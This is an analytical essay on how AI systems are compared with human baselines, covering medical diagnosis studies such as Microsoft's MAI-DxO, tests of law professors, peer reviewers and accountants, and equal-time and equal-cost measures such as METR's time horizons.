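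A test of an old model can support a claim about that model, but broader claims are harder to justify. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. In their hypothetical example, GPT-4o mini does badly at diagnosis without reasoning or web search, and the abstract says that language models fail at it. A doctor who read only the abstract wouldn't learn how limited the test was. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the studies with better models, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would change.

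### Two proposals for a human scale

In 2026 two groups proposed more general human baselines. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes testing people and AI systems on private tasks covering ten abilities, including memory, reasoning and social cognition. A representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school would get the same instructions, answer format and access to tools as the system. A profile would then show the percentage of people the system outscores on each ability.

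The comparison that Burnell and colleagues propose would avoid the problem with ImageNet, where one or two people stood for everyone. It would also be more informative than the Atari scores, because a percentile shows what share of people a system beats, not only whether it beats the average. But "human level" would mean the level of adults with a certain amount of schooling. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because many real tasks need knowledge that people usually get from growing up and going to school. The comparison would exclude people who left school at 14, although many of them do skilled work.

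Most people would still beat a system that scored just above the human median on all ten abilities at something. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten can match at least half the sample. This is true of each ability separately, but it needn't be the same half each time. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be below the median on all ten, and the same share would be above it on all ten. Real abilities tend to go together, so both groups would be larger, but it would still be unusual for a person to be just above the median on everything.

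Equal access to tools could be hard to arrange. Burnell and colleagues want to test a system together with its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and testers may not be able to separate them. If a system can run code internally, people would need a computer to match it, and the test might then measure programming skill. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, comparing it to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

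Romero and colleagues want a scale based on everyone alive. They rate each question by the proportion of the world's population, *p*, who could answer it:

level = −log_*B*(*p*),

where *B* is a base that they adjust for each ability. If *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten could answer is at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and one in 100,000 at level 5. A system that can handle questions at a given level has a place on the same scale. When developers replace an easy benchmark with a harder one, the scale would still apply, because it rates the questions rather than the whole test.

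No one has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues estimate *p* from the results of existing tests, including PISA and TIMSS, two international studies of schoolchildren. They describe the people who took each test to a language model and ask it to predict how the whole world would do, taking account of age, schooling, language and other differences. To check the method, they had the model predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and with the best instructions the errors were small. This is reasonable evidence that the method works within the populations tested, but weaker evidence that it works for people whom such tests seldom reach, who include much of the world.

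The choice between these populations can decide whether a system counts as human-level. Suppose half of educated adults can answer a certain question, but only a fifth of all people can. A system that can only just answer such questions is average among educated adults, the population DeepMind uses, but ahead of four-fifths of all people. Part of this difference would come from skills other than reasoning. A randomly chosen person may be a small child or unable to read, and would fail a written reasoning problem without necessarily reasoning badly.

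DeepMind's proposal seems better for a claim about ordinary adults, because it relies on scores from real people in a group that readers can identify. The worldwide scale has an advantage at the highest levels, where samples include too few people. A sample of 1,000 adults would include only about ten from the top 1%, and probably nobody with an ability found in one person in 100,000. But the worldwide scale's estimates also have the least data behind them at those levels.

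A representative sample also contains few specialists. GPT-4 would probably have beaten nearly all of DeepMind's educated adults on the bar exam, since most of them have never studied law, but that result wouldn't show how it compares with lawyers.

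## Professionals against models, and what the professionals were denied

To compare a model with lawyers or doctors, a researcher has to recruit some and decide which of their usual books, software and colleagues they may consult. A test without these is easier to run, but it may understate how well the professionals perform in practice.

In 2019 Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues reviewed 82 studies of how well programs detect disease from medical scans. Only 14 of the studies tested the program and health professionals on the same cases and took those cases from outside the program's training data. In those 14, the programs detected 87.0% of the cases of disease and the professionals 86.4%. Only four studies gave the professionals the extra information about patients that they would have had in practice.

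A year later, Myura Nagendran and colleagues looked at 81 non-randomised studies that compared imaging programs with clinicians. Six took place in a real clinical setting, and the median number of experts per study was four. Even so, 61 of the abstracts said the program did at least as well as the clinicians. Each program did one narrow job, such as spotting a tumour on a scan. Language models have since let researchers test something closer to a whole consultation.

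### Microsoft's diagnostic puzzles

In June 2025 Microsoft announced that its system MAI-DxO had solved 85.5% of a set of difficult medical cases, while a group of experienced doctors had solved 20%. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the test was built from 304 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The player, who may be a doctor or a model, first sees two or three sentences about a patient, such as a woman of 29 with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils. The player can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case report and reveals a finding only when the player asks for it. If the player orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the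 test was the wrong one to order.

Another model scores the diagnosis from one to five. A score of four or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's own physicians independently scored 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model's score on five of them. The team also added up what the tests and visits would have cost.

MAI-DxO is a harness in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests to distinguish between them, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

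| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO running o3, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO running o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

King and Nori (2025) wrote in Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that MAI-DxO was more accurate and cheaper than the physicians. That is true of the version that scored 79.9%, but the version that produced the headline figure of 85.5% cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians. The table also shows that most of the lead in accuracy came from the language model o3, while the panel mainly saved money.

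The physicians attempted only the 56 newest cases, while the models' scores cover all 304. This mismatch doesn't explain the gap, because the models tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. Most of the 56 also appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have been trained on the answers.

### The ban on looking things up

Nori and colleagues told the physicians not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, and the physicians had no textbooks or colleagues to consult either. The team banned online sources because the original case reports are online, so a physician could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. The team also wanted to measure what the physicians themselves could do, and search engines show summaries written by AI. King and Nori called this setup "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

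Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the physicians worked without textbooks, imaging resources or colleagues, which are core to modern medicine. They also think 21 generalists are too few for broad conclusions. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* adds that the physicians couldn't refer a case to a specialist, as a generalist normally would with such patients.

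The team's reasons justify keeping the physicians off the open web, but not taking away their textbooks. Microsoft could have provided a closed library of standard references that excluded the case reports, or used unpublished cases.

The ban disadvantaged the physicians more than MAI-DxO, although both had to get their information from the Gatekeeper. A language model is trained on a vast amount of medical text and can recall much of it, while physicians keep references at hand because they can't remember that much. The rules are less equal in some studies. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), a study of 110 rare-disease cases, nine clinicians worked without references while the AI system could retrieve information from a medical knowledge base.

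Even without the ban, textbooks alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap in Microsoft's result. The physicians got about 80% of the cases wrong, and to match the cheaper version of MAI-DxO, they would have had to use their references to solve three out of every four of those. A larger sample of similar physicians probably wouldn't have closed the gap either, since the best of the 21 scored only 41%.

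The physicians had other disadvantages besides the ban. Of the 21, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The team set no time limit but asked them to finish as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each. In a hospital, doctors can spend days on such a patient and call in several specialists.

The answer key comes from the case reports, so it records what hospital teams concluded with all their resources. A test built this way can't show that a machine is better than such a team, because the team's diagnosis counts as correct. Nori and colleagues ask whether individual physicians or whole hospital teams are the right comparison. Their result is good evidence that MAI-DxO beats a generalist who works alone, quickly and from memory.

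The test is weaker evidence about everyday medicine because none of its 304 patients was healthy. Suppose 10 of a clinic's 10,000 patients have a rare disease, and a system recognises all ten but also suspects the disease in 5% of the others. It would raise about 500 false alarms in the clinic, yet score 100% on a test that included only those ten patients.

Choosing hard cases may also exaggerate an AI system's lead. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports results for 150 primary-care cases at three levels of complexity. An AI system called Doctorina ranked the right diagnosis first in 83.5% of the simplest cases, compared with 63.9% for physicians. On the most complex cases it scored 80.0% and the physicians 36.7%, so its lead grew from about 20 percentage points to 43. Only 15 cases were at the highest level, but the physicians' scores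 fell with each increase in complexity while Doctorina's hardly changed.

### Doctors with their usual tools

Later studies have let doctors look things up, though not on Microsoft's puzzles. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes an experiment in which 101 American physicians worked on cases that generalists had referred to specialists for advice. There were three conditions: conventional resources but no AI, the language model GPT-5.4, and any tool the physicians liked. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources alone.

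Some physicians who could use AI didn't, and the gap between them and those who did was even larger than the gap between the conditions. But physicians who choose to use a new tool may differ in other ways, so the comparison between the randomly assigned conditions is more reliable. It shows that the usual references leave room for improvement, but not how the physicians would have compared with GPT-5.4 working alone.

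An experiment can also directly measure how much a ban on references lowers professionals' scores. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026), each physician first diagnosed five cases from memory, then reconsidered them with either the internet alone or the internet plus an AI system called RaDaR. The change in the internet-only group shows how much a closed-book score understates what physicians can do, although a second look at a case might help a little by itself. The difference between the two groups shows what the AI adds.

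### Three tests from 2026

Other professions have since had similar tests. *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, compared answers to law students' questions. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared reviews of unpublished academic papers. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a test of accountants by the company Mercor.

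| | Contract law | Peer review | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16 professors | Outside experts, who wrote 134 reviews | 12 licensed accountants |
| Time | About 3 minutes to write an answer | Ordinary reviewing, done before the comparison | Mostly 30 to 180 minutes per task |
| Tools | Asked to avoid research | Paper and supplementary files | Company files, but no AI or coworkers |
| Pay | None mentioned in the methods | Paid "well", with no figure | Hired, with no figure in Barton's summary |
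| Judges | The same professors, blind | An AI model, and three former editors, blind | A list of criteria |
| Result | Judges preferred the models 75% of the time | Editors preferred the AI in 26 of 30 judgments | People averaged 37%, the best models about 100% |

### Law professors with three minutes

Salinas and colleagues invited all 60 professors who had recently taught contract law from a particular casebook, and 16 took part. Professors at the most prestigious schools were over-represented. Each wrote answers to ten questions from colleagues, such as whether a counteroffer cancels the original offer. The researchers asked them to answer as they would after class. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions and had to keep to the professors' typical length, about 90 words. NotebookLM could also consult the casebook.

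The professors then compared pairs of unlabelled answers, never including their own, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They made 2,918 choices, some of them between the two AI systems. All 16 preferred the AI answers to their colleagues' more often than not. The weakest professor won 3% of comparisons with the models, and the strongest won 51%. The professors marked 12.1% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.5% of the models'.

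This margin is small enough that the test conditions could matter. The professors would have tied if they had won a third of the comparisons they lost. A professor with ten minutes and the casebook could check a half-remembered ruling, and some of the harmful answers may have been mistakes that such a check would catch. But the result was much the same when Salinas and colleagues left out answers on topics the professors said they didn't know well.

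NotebookLM did slightly worse than Gemini even though it had the casebook. The book could still have helped the professors, because a professor who has forgotten the facts of a case needs to look them up, whereas Gemini's training data may already have covered the material.

The time limit is realistic for the job in the test, though. A student who asks a professor a question after class gets a quick answer from memory, and the study shows that professors usually prefer a model's answer to one like that. It doesn't show that the models know contract law better than the professors do, and it didn't measure how much students learned from the answers.

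### Peer reviewers at their best

King and Worthington used existing reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to suggest improvements to a paper before its author submits it to a journal. The study covers 124 papers from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. This human baseline comes from ordinary paid work, so it avoids most of the problems with Microsoft's baseline. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, says the design in a way favoured the humans.

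Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In one it had only the human reviewers' instructions, and in the other it had a specially written prompt and could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged each pair of reviews. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area they examined, such as methods and writing.

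An AI judge may prefer the way AI writes, so the team rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner notes that the AI reviews still led. They also led among reviews of similar length. The best check came from three former journal editors, who didn't know that any of the reviews came from an AI. But the editors saw only ten pairs, so their 30 judgments are weaker evidence than 30 judgments of different papers would be.

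Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections. Few of the papers were qualitative, an AI created the categories for comparing reviews, and the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. The last point matters most, because an editor from another field could prefer a fluent but mistaken review. However, the AI reviews contained about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could read the full paper.

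A person who reviewed a draft in 2019 could draw only on research available then, but Claude Opus 4.8 may have learned from work published years later. King and Worthington acknowledge this advantage and tested for it. It should be smallest for the newest papers, so those make the fairest comparison.

None of these conditions seems likely to reverse the result for the model King and Worthington tested. Other models have done worse. They cite a study of 119 papers at the journal *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. rapidPeer's reviews are meant to help authors improve their papers, but King and Worthington didn't measure whether authors improved their papers more after reading the AI's comments.

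### Accountants and hidden traps

Mercor's accountants were all licensed and averaged five and a half years of experience, although Barton calls them junior. They did four tasks based on closing a company's books at the end of a month. For each task, they had to find the right numbers in the company's files, do the calculations and fill in a table. Their scores ranged from 0% to about 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time.

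Help could not have put the accountants ahead on these tasks, because the model's score was perfect, but it could have brought them much closer. Barton explains that the task authors originally set out to defeat AI models, so the requirements they hid in the files built on one another. If ten figures in a table all depend on one invoice in an obscure folder, an accountant who misses the invoice may get all ten wrong. In an office, a coworker who knows the client might mention the invoice, or a manager might notice that the total looks odd.

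The low human scores did not surprise the task authors, who had expected an average of 30% from junior accountants and 55% from more experienced ones. One of them said that "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". The tasks mostly demanded exactness and attention to detail, which are hard for humans. Accountants need these skills at work, but they are secondary in a test of who understands accounting better.

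The tasks were also simplified versions of those in Mercor's regular accounting benchmark. On longer jobs in banking, law and consulting, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 75.5%, so the perfect result doesn't extend to professional work in general. Barton says plainly that the scores don't mean accountants are replaceable. Mercor sells evaluations and expert-made tasks to AI developers, and Barton concludes that benchmarks should move on to work that people can't do or can't afford to do, which would create demand for what Mercor sells. This commercial interest is a reason to want someone else to repeat the test, though not a reason to disbelieve the scores.

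### Which professional to compare with

Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but gave up because the models did so well alone that there was no room for improvement. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should make such measurements much more often. They think testing a machine alone against a person alone encourages developers to build replacements for workers, and they would rather test how much more a person can achieve with the machine's help.

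Someone who disagrees with this argument about what developers ought to build can still accept its point about measurement, that a machine's own score can be a poor guide to how useful it is to a person. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Gagan Bansal and others showing that a more accurate program can make a team perform worse if people can't tell when it will be wrong.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. If the doctor working with it corrects five of its 20 mistakes but overrules eight of its right answers, the team gets 77 right, three fewer than the AI alone. To do better than the AI, the doctor would have had to correct at least nine mistakes or overrule no more than four right answers.

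Results from real human-AI teams are mixed. *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025) compares eye doctors' diagnoses before and after they saw the answer of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google. AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 83% of cases. Fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, went from 78% to 86%, while more junior doctors went from 90% to 89%. The differences are small and the samples modest, so this is weak evidence that a doctor and AMIE together do better than either alone.

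How much a person can add depends on whether the person and the machine fail on different cases. In the primary-care study, five AI systems all missed the diagnosis in eight of the 150 cases, and in seven of those eight every physician who tried also missed it. Doctorina missed 27 cases in total, and in 19 of those, at least one other AI system got the diagnosis right. Another AI might therefore have been a useful second opinion, if someone could tell which of the two to believe.

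The usual objection to testing human-machine teams is that it is slow and expensive, because people must take part every time a new model appears. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and suggest keeping cheap machine-only tests for early screening and using full team tests for systems that are close to being used. They also say that the two kinds of test measure different things.

The argument for testing physicians unaided is that it isolates their own ability. If the physicians in Microsoft's study had used ChatGPT, their score would have been partly ChatGPT's. This is a good reason to exclude AI from such a test, but a weaker reason to exclude textbooks, because a closed-book test measures memory as well as reasoning, and the model already retains much of the textbooks' content. An experimenter who wants to compare diagnostic reasoning should give both sides the same reference materials.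 That would reduce the model's advantage in recall, though the model would still read faster.

An unaided baseline therefore shows only how people working from memory compare with a model. A hospital deciding whether to introduce an AI system needs to know whether the system would improve on current care, so the baseline should be doctors with their normal references and colleagues. If the hospital already uses AI and wants to know whether a doctor should check every diagnosis, it has to compare the AI alone with a doctor and the AI working together.

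The tools doctors normally use are also changing. When physicians in the *First, do NOHARM* experiment could use anything they liked, some chose chatbots and commercial AI products. As more doctors use AI at work, a baseline of doctors with their usual tools will increasingly include AI. Researchers who want to compare results from different years will have to record which tools each doctor used.

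## Comparisons at equal time and equal cost

Experimenters can give the AI and the human equal amounts of a resource, such as time or money, instead of matching their abilities. They then don't have to decide whether perfect recall is an unfair advantage, because it affects the result only through what the AI achieves with it within the budget. But who wins can depend on which resource is matched.

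Suppose an engineer takes eight hours to fix a fault, succeeds 90% of the time and earns $100 an hour. A machine succeeds 30% of the time, and each try takes it an hour and costs $200. If each gets one try, the engineer wins by 90% to 30%. In the engineer's eight hours, though, the machine can try eight times. Its chance of failing every time is 0.7⁸, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 1 − 0.06 = 94%,

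which beats the engineer. At equal cost the order changes again. The engineer's $800 pays for only four tries, and 1 − 0.7⁴ is about 76%.

### When repeated attempts help

The 94% is useful only if there is a way to recognise the right answer among the eight. If the task is to fix a faulty program, running each answer may be enough. If someone has to pick an answer at random, the success rate falls back to 30%. Choosing the most common answer is a partial solution. If the wrong answers are all different, the right one wins whenever it appears at least twice, which happens about 74% of the time. If the machine keeps making the same mistake, that mistake will usually be the most common answer.

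The calculation also assumes that tries are independent, but models tend to succeed or fail on the same tasks every time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Systems gave the same result in every run on 83% of the tasks they tried, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent.

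*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives a similar example. On tasks that GPT-5 should complete about half the time, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each try had an independent 50% chance of success, eight tries would solve a task more than 99% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, eight tries would solve at most about two-thirds of the tasks.

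The research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on 48 very hard mathematics problems, and it solved six each time. If every problem had offered the same one-in-eight chance on each run, the two runs together should have solved about 11 different problems. They solved eight, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

### RE-Bench, 2024

In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, which compared human experts with AI agents (models that work through a task on their own) at several time budgets. It has seven tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a training script run faster without changing what it does. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts.

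| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

Wijk and colleagues counted four separate eight-hour attempts as 32 human hours and kept the best score, so no expert worked for the full 32 hours. They also split the agents' time into separate runs, often much shorter than eight hours. The last row therefore compares the best of several experts with the best of many agent runs. One expert with four working days might have done better by building on the first day's work.

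Keeping the best score from several attempts is fair when the players could have picked out that attempt themselves. If the task is to make a script faster, for example, they can time each version. Keeping the best score is less fair when the task is to predict the best settings for a model using only experiments less than a fiftieth of its size. The players can't check that prediction within the rules, so picking the best of several answers afterwards uses information they didn't have.

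The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, and much more cheaply. At equal cost, the agents would have had many more runs, and the experts would have needed a larger budget to overtake them. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the experts could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

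### Eight teams of mathematicians

Pooling made an even bigger difference in a contest that Epoch AI held at MIT in 2025. About 40 strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics. They could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* compares them with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of the time:

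| | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 22% |
| Solved by at least one of the eight teams | 35% |

The model's lead over the average team was less than one problem. The pooled score favors people because it gives them eight chances to the model's one. The average score is probably a little too low, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. Epoch AI put the fair human figure between the two scores, at around 20–30%. It had chosen problems to suit the participants' knowledge, since the contest was meant to test reasoning and no mathematician knows every field in the full benchmark.

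A team had about 12 minutes per problem and o4-mini took 5 to 20, so the contest roughly matched the two on elapsed time. But four or five people worked at once, so a team spent nearly an hour of human work per problem. The Olympiad comparisons have the opposite problem, because there the machine may work in parallel. Epoch AI thinks people might have improved a lot with more time, and points to machine-learning tasks on which people kept improving after AI systems had levelled off.

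Much stronger models have since replaced o4-mini, so the result is mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the leader on mathematics benchmarks.

### How a time horizon works

METR's best-known measure uses human time in another way, as a measure of how hard a task is. People attempt each task first, with bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another two hours, the length is one hour. Then a model tries the same task several times. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the model's results on all the tasks, which amounts to

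chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (*h* ÷ *t*)^β,

where *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and β are numbers chosen to fit that model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is 1 and the model succeeds half the time. So *h* is the model's *50% time horizon*, and β sets how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A model that succeeds at half of the tasks that take people ten hours would typically still fail one in five of the tasks that take them about two hours.

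A model with a ten-hour horizon is expected to complete half of the tasks that take people ten hours. The model itself usually works for much less time, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR. A person with ten hours to spend might finish far more than half of these tasks, so a ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model is as good as that person.

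| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| o3 | 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The values come from successive versions of the test, and the recent values are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Few tasks were still hard enough to tell the best models apart, and METR, where Cotra works, had often guessed the human times for the longest tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

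METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, in the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Faisal also says that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. The doubling time was about seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR (2026) put it at 131 days for models since 2023.

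The update also covered work that needs more judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence about how well models do work whose results cannot be checked automatically.

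Even within software, equal steps in human time don't always mean equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI systems. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was thus much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. One reason may be that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer, as Kwa and colleagues saw in recordings.

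Other tasks take people a long time only because they involve a skill that is hard for humans. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that AI systems can quickly do some things that would take a person an extremely long time, but fail at simple spatial puzzles.

### Whose time METR measures

Most of the people METR timed were contractors who had never seen the code. To find out how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues timed both contractors and the staff who maintain the code on real tasks from one of METR's software projects.

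| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "no such file or directory" error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical routine | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Half of a two-part problem | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and the one who spent 113 minutes still produced work that needed changes before anyone could use it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. For example, three models of the time never added the comments properly in about 30 tries, which would be surprising if the job took five minutes but not if it took an hour and a half.

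A horizon of two hours in contractor time could therefore mean roughly 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. But the same divisor shouldn't be used for every horizon. In METR's four examples, the contractor needed about 60 to 90 extra minutes whether the job took the maintainer five minutes or 20, which suggests that much of the delay was a fixed amount of time spent getting to know the project. An extra hour and a half makes a five-minute job 19 times as long but adds less than 4% to a 40-hour one. Four jobs are too few to establish this pattern, and a larger project would take longer to learn. Kwa and colleagues note that companies often need weeks to train a new engineer.

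METR replies that its ordinary tasks, unlike these jobs, come with clear instructions and need little background knowledge, so the difference between newcomers and experienced staff should be smaller. It also tells readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new employee or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. METR adds that an ordinary newcomer might have taken longer than the contractors, who had about five years' experience on average and had mostly attended one of the world's top 100 universities.

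METR's use of contractor time is reasonable for comparing abilities, because both the contractors and the model are new to the project. An employer who already has a maintainer needs to compare the model against the maintainer's time instead. The maintainer already knows the code, so contractor time would be a handicapped baseline.

The choice of person has much less effect on forecasts. A model whose horizon is 18 times too short would catch up in about 15 months if horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months and the factor of 18 stayed the same for longer tasks.

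*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies count the hours of staff who know the work well, part of the gap may come from this same difference between newcomers and experts. The rest could come from real work being messier than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length.

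### People who failed or gave up

METR's task lengths leave out people who failed. If one person finishes a task in an hour and two others give up after three, the task counts as one hour long. For the largest group of tasks, Kwa and colleagues used 286 successful attempts out of about 460. Leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, so it understates the models' horizons. (ARC-AGI-3's baseline has a similar feature, since it covers only people who finished the level.)

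Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for doing it this way. They would have needed far more attempts to work out how each person's chance of success grows with time. Many people also failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or a METR pay scheme that rewarded giving up early and moving on to an easier task. They accept that the bias could matter on the longest tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeeded.

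Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the human contractors, using the same method as for models. The result was 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues think the pay scheme made this figure artificially low, so it is poor evidence that models overtook people in 2025.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, estimates that counting failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28–47%, so ten hours would become 13 to 15. Differences between individuals matter more. If the people METR timed differed from the norm as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

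METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that the analysis couldn't test. This would make the hard tasks look too short and could distort the trend. Nguyen and Fithian add that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates rather than measured times. The trend is therefore better supported than any single horizon, at least up to the task lengths that people have worked through.

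### A physicist's day for under three dollars

The clearest recent comparison of costs is in theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished problems from specialists. It describes the problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known methods to get a new result. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI.

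GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50. The run cost $116, or $2.33 per problem. If a typical problem takes an expert one day, at $500 a day, the model was about 200 times cheaper. The expert times are estimates, but even at a tenth of a day per problem, the model would still be about 20 times cheaper.

Comparisons at equal time also depend on whose time is counted. One problem adapts an earlier calculation about black holes, and someone who co-wrote the original paper needed about a day to solve it. Chandra and colleagues estimate that the few other experts able to solve it would have needed several days. The one-day figure therefore slightly overstates how fast human experts are, because it comes from someone who already knew the calculation.

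The experts made mistakes too. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the human solutions. The experts had also chosen the problems themselves, so a physicist working on someone else's problem would probably make more mistakes. The team ran each model only once. Another run might give a slightly different score, but that would hardly change the cost comparison.

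Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of the physics literature, and say that a person couldn't understand the notation in one problem without looking up an earlier paper. Someone buying calculations gets this memory as part of the $2.33, but in a comparison of physical reasoning, the model had help from a separate skill that humans find hard.

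### What "equal cost" leaves out

The $2.33 is what a customer pays to run the model. A comparison that included the cost of creating the ability would add the model's training and the physicist's education. These costs differ mainly in how many jobs share them. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training. If the model then does a billion jobs, training adds $1 to each, but if it does only a million, training adds $1,000. The cost of a physicist's education is spread over one career. If the education costs $500,000 and the career lasts 8,000 working days, it adds about $60 a day.

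Adding the costs of education and training to these prices would count some of the money twice, because a physicist's salary already repays part of the education and the price of using a model may already repay part of the training. A buyer can compare prices alone. Someone asking whether it is cheaper to bring people or machines to this level needs the full totals, and has to decide how much of a model's cost to count, since the same model also writes code and answers medical questions.

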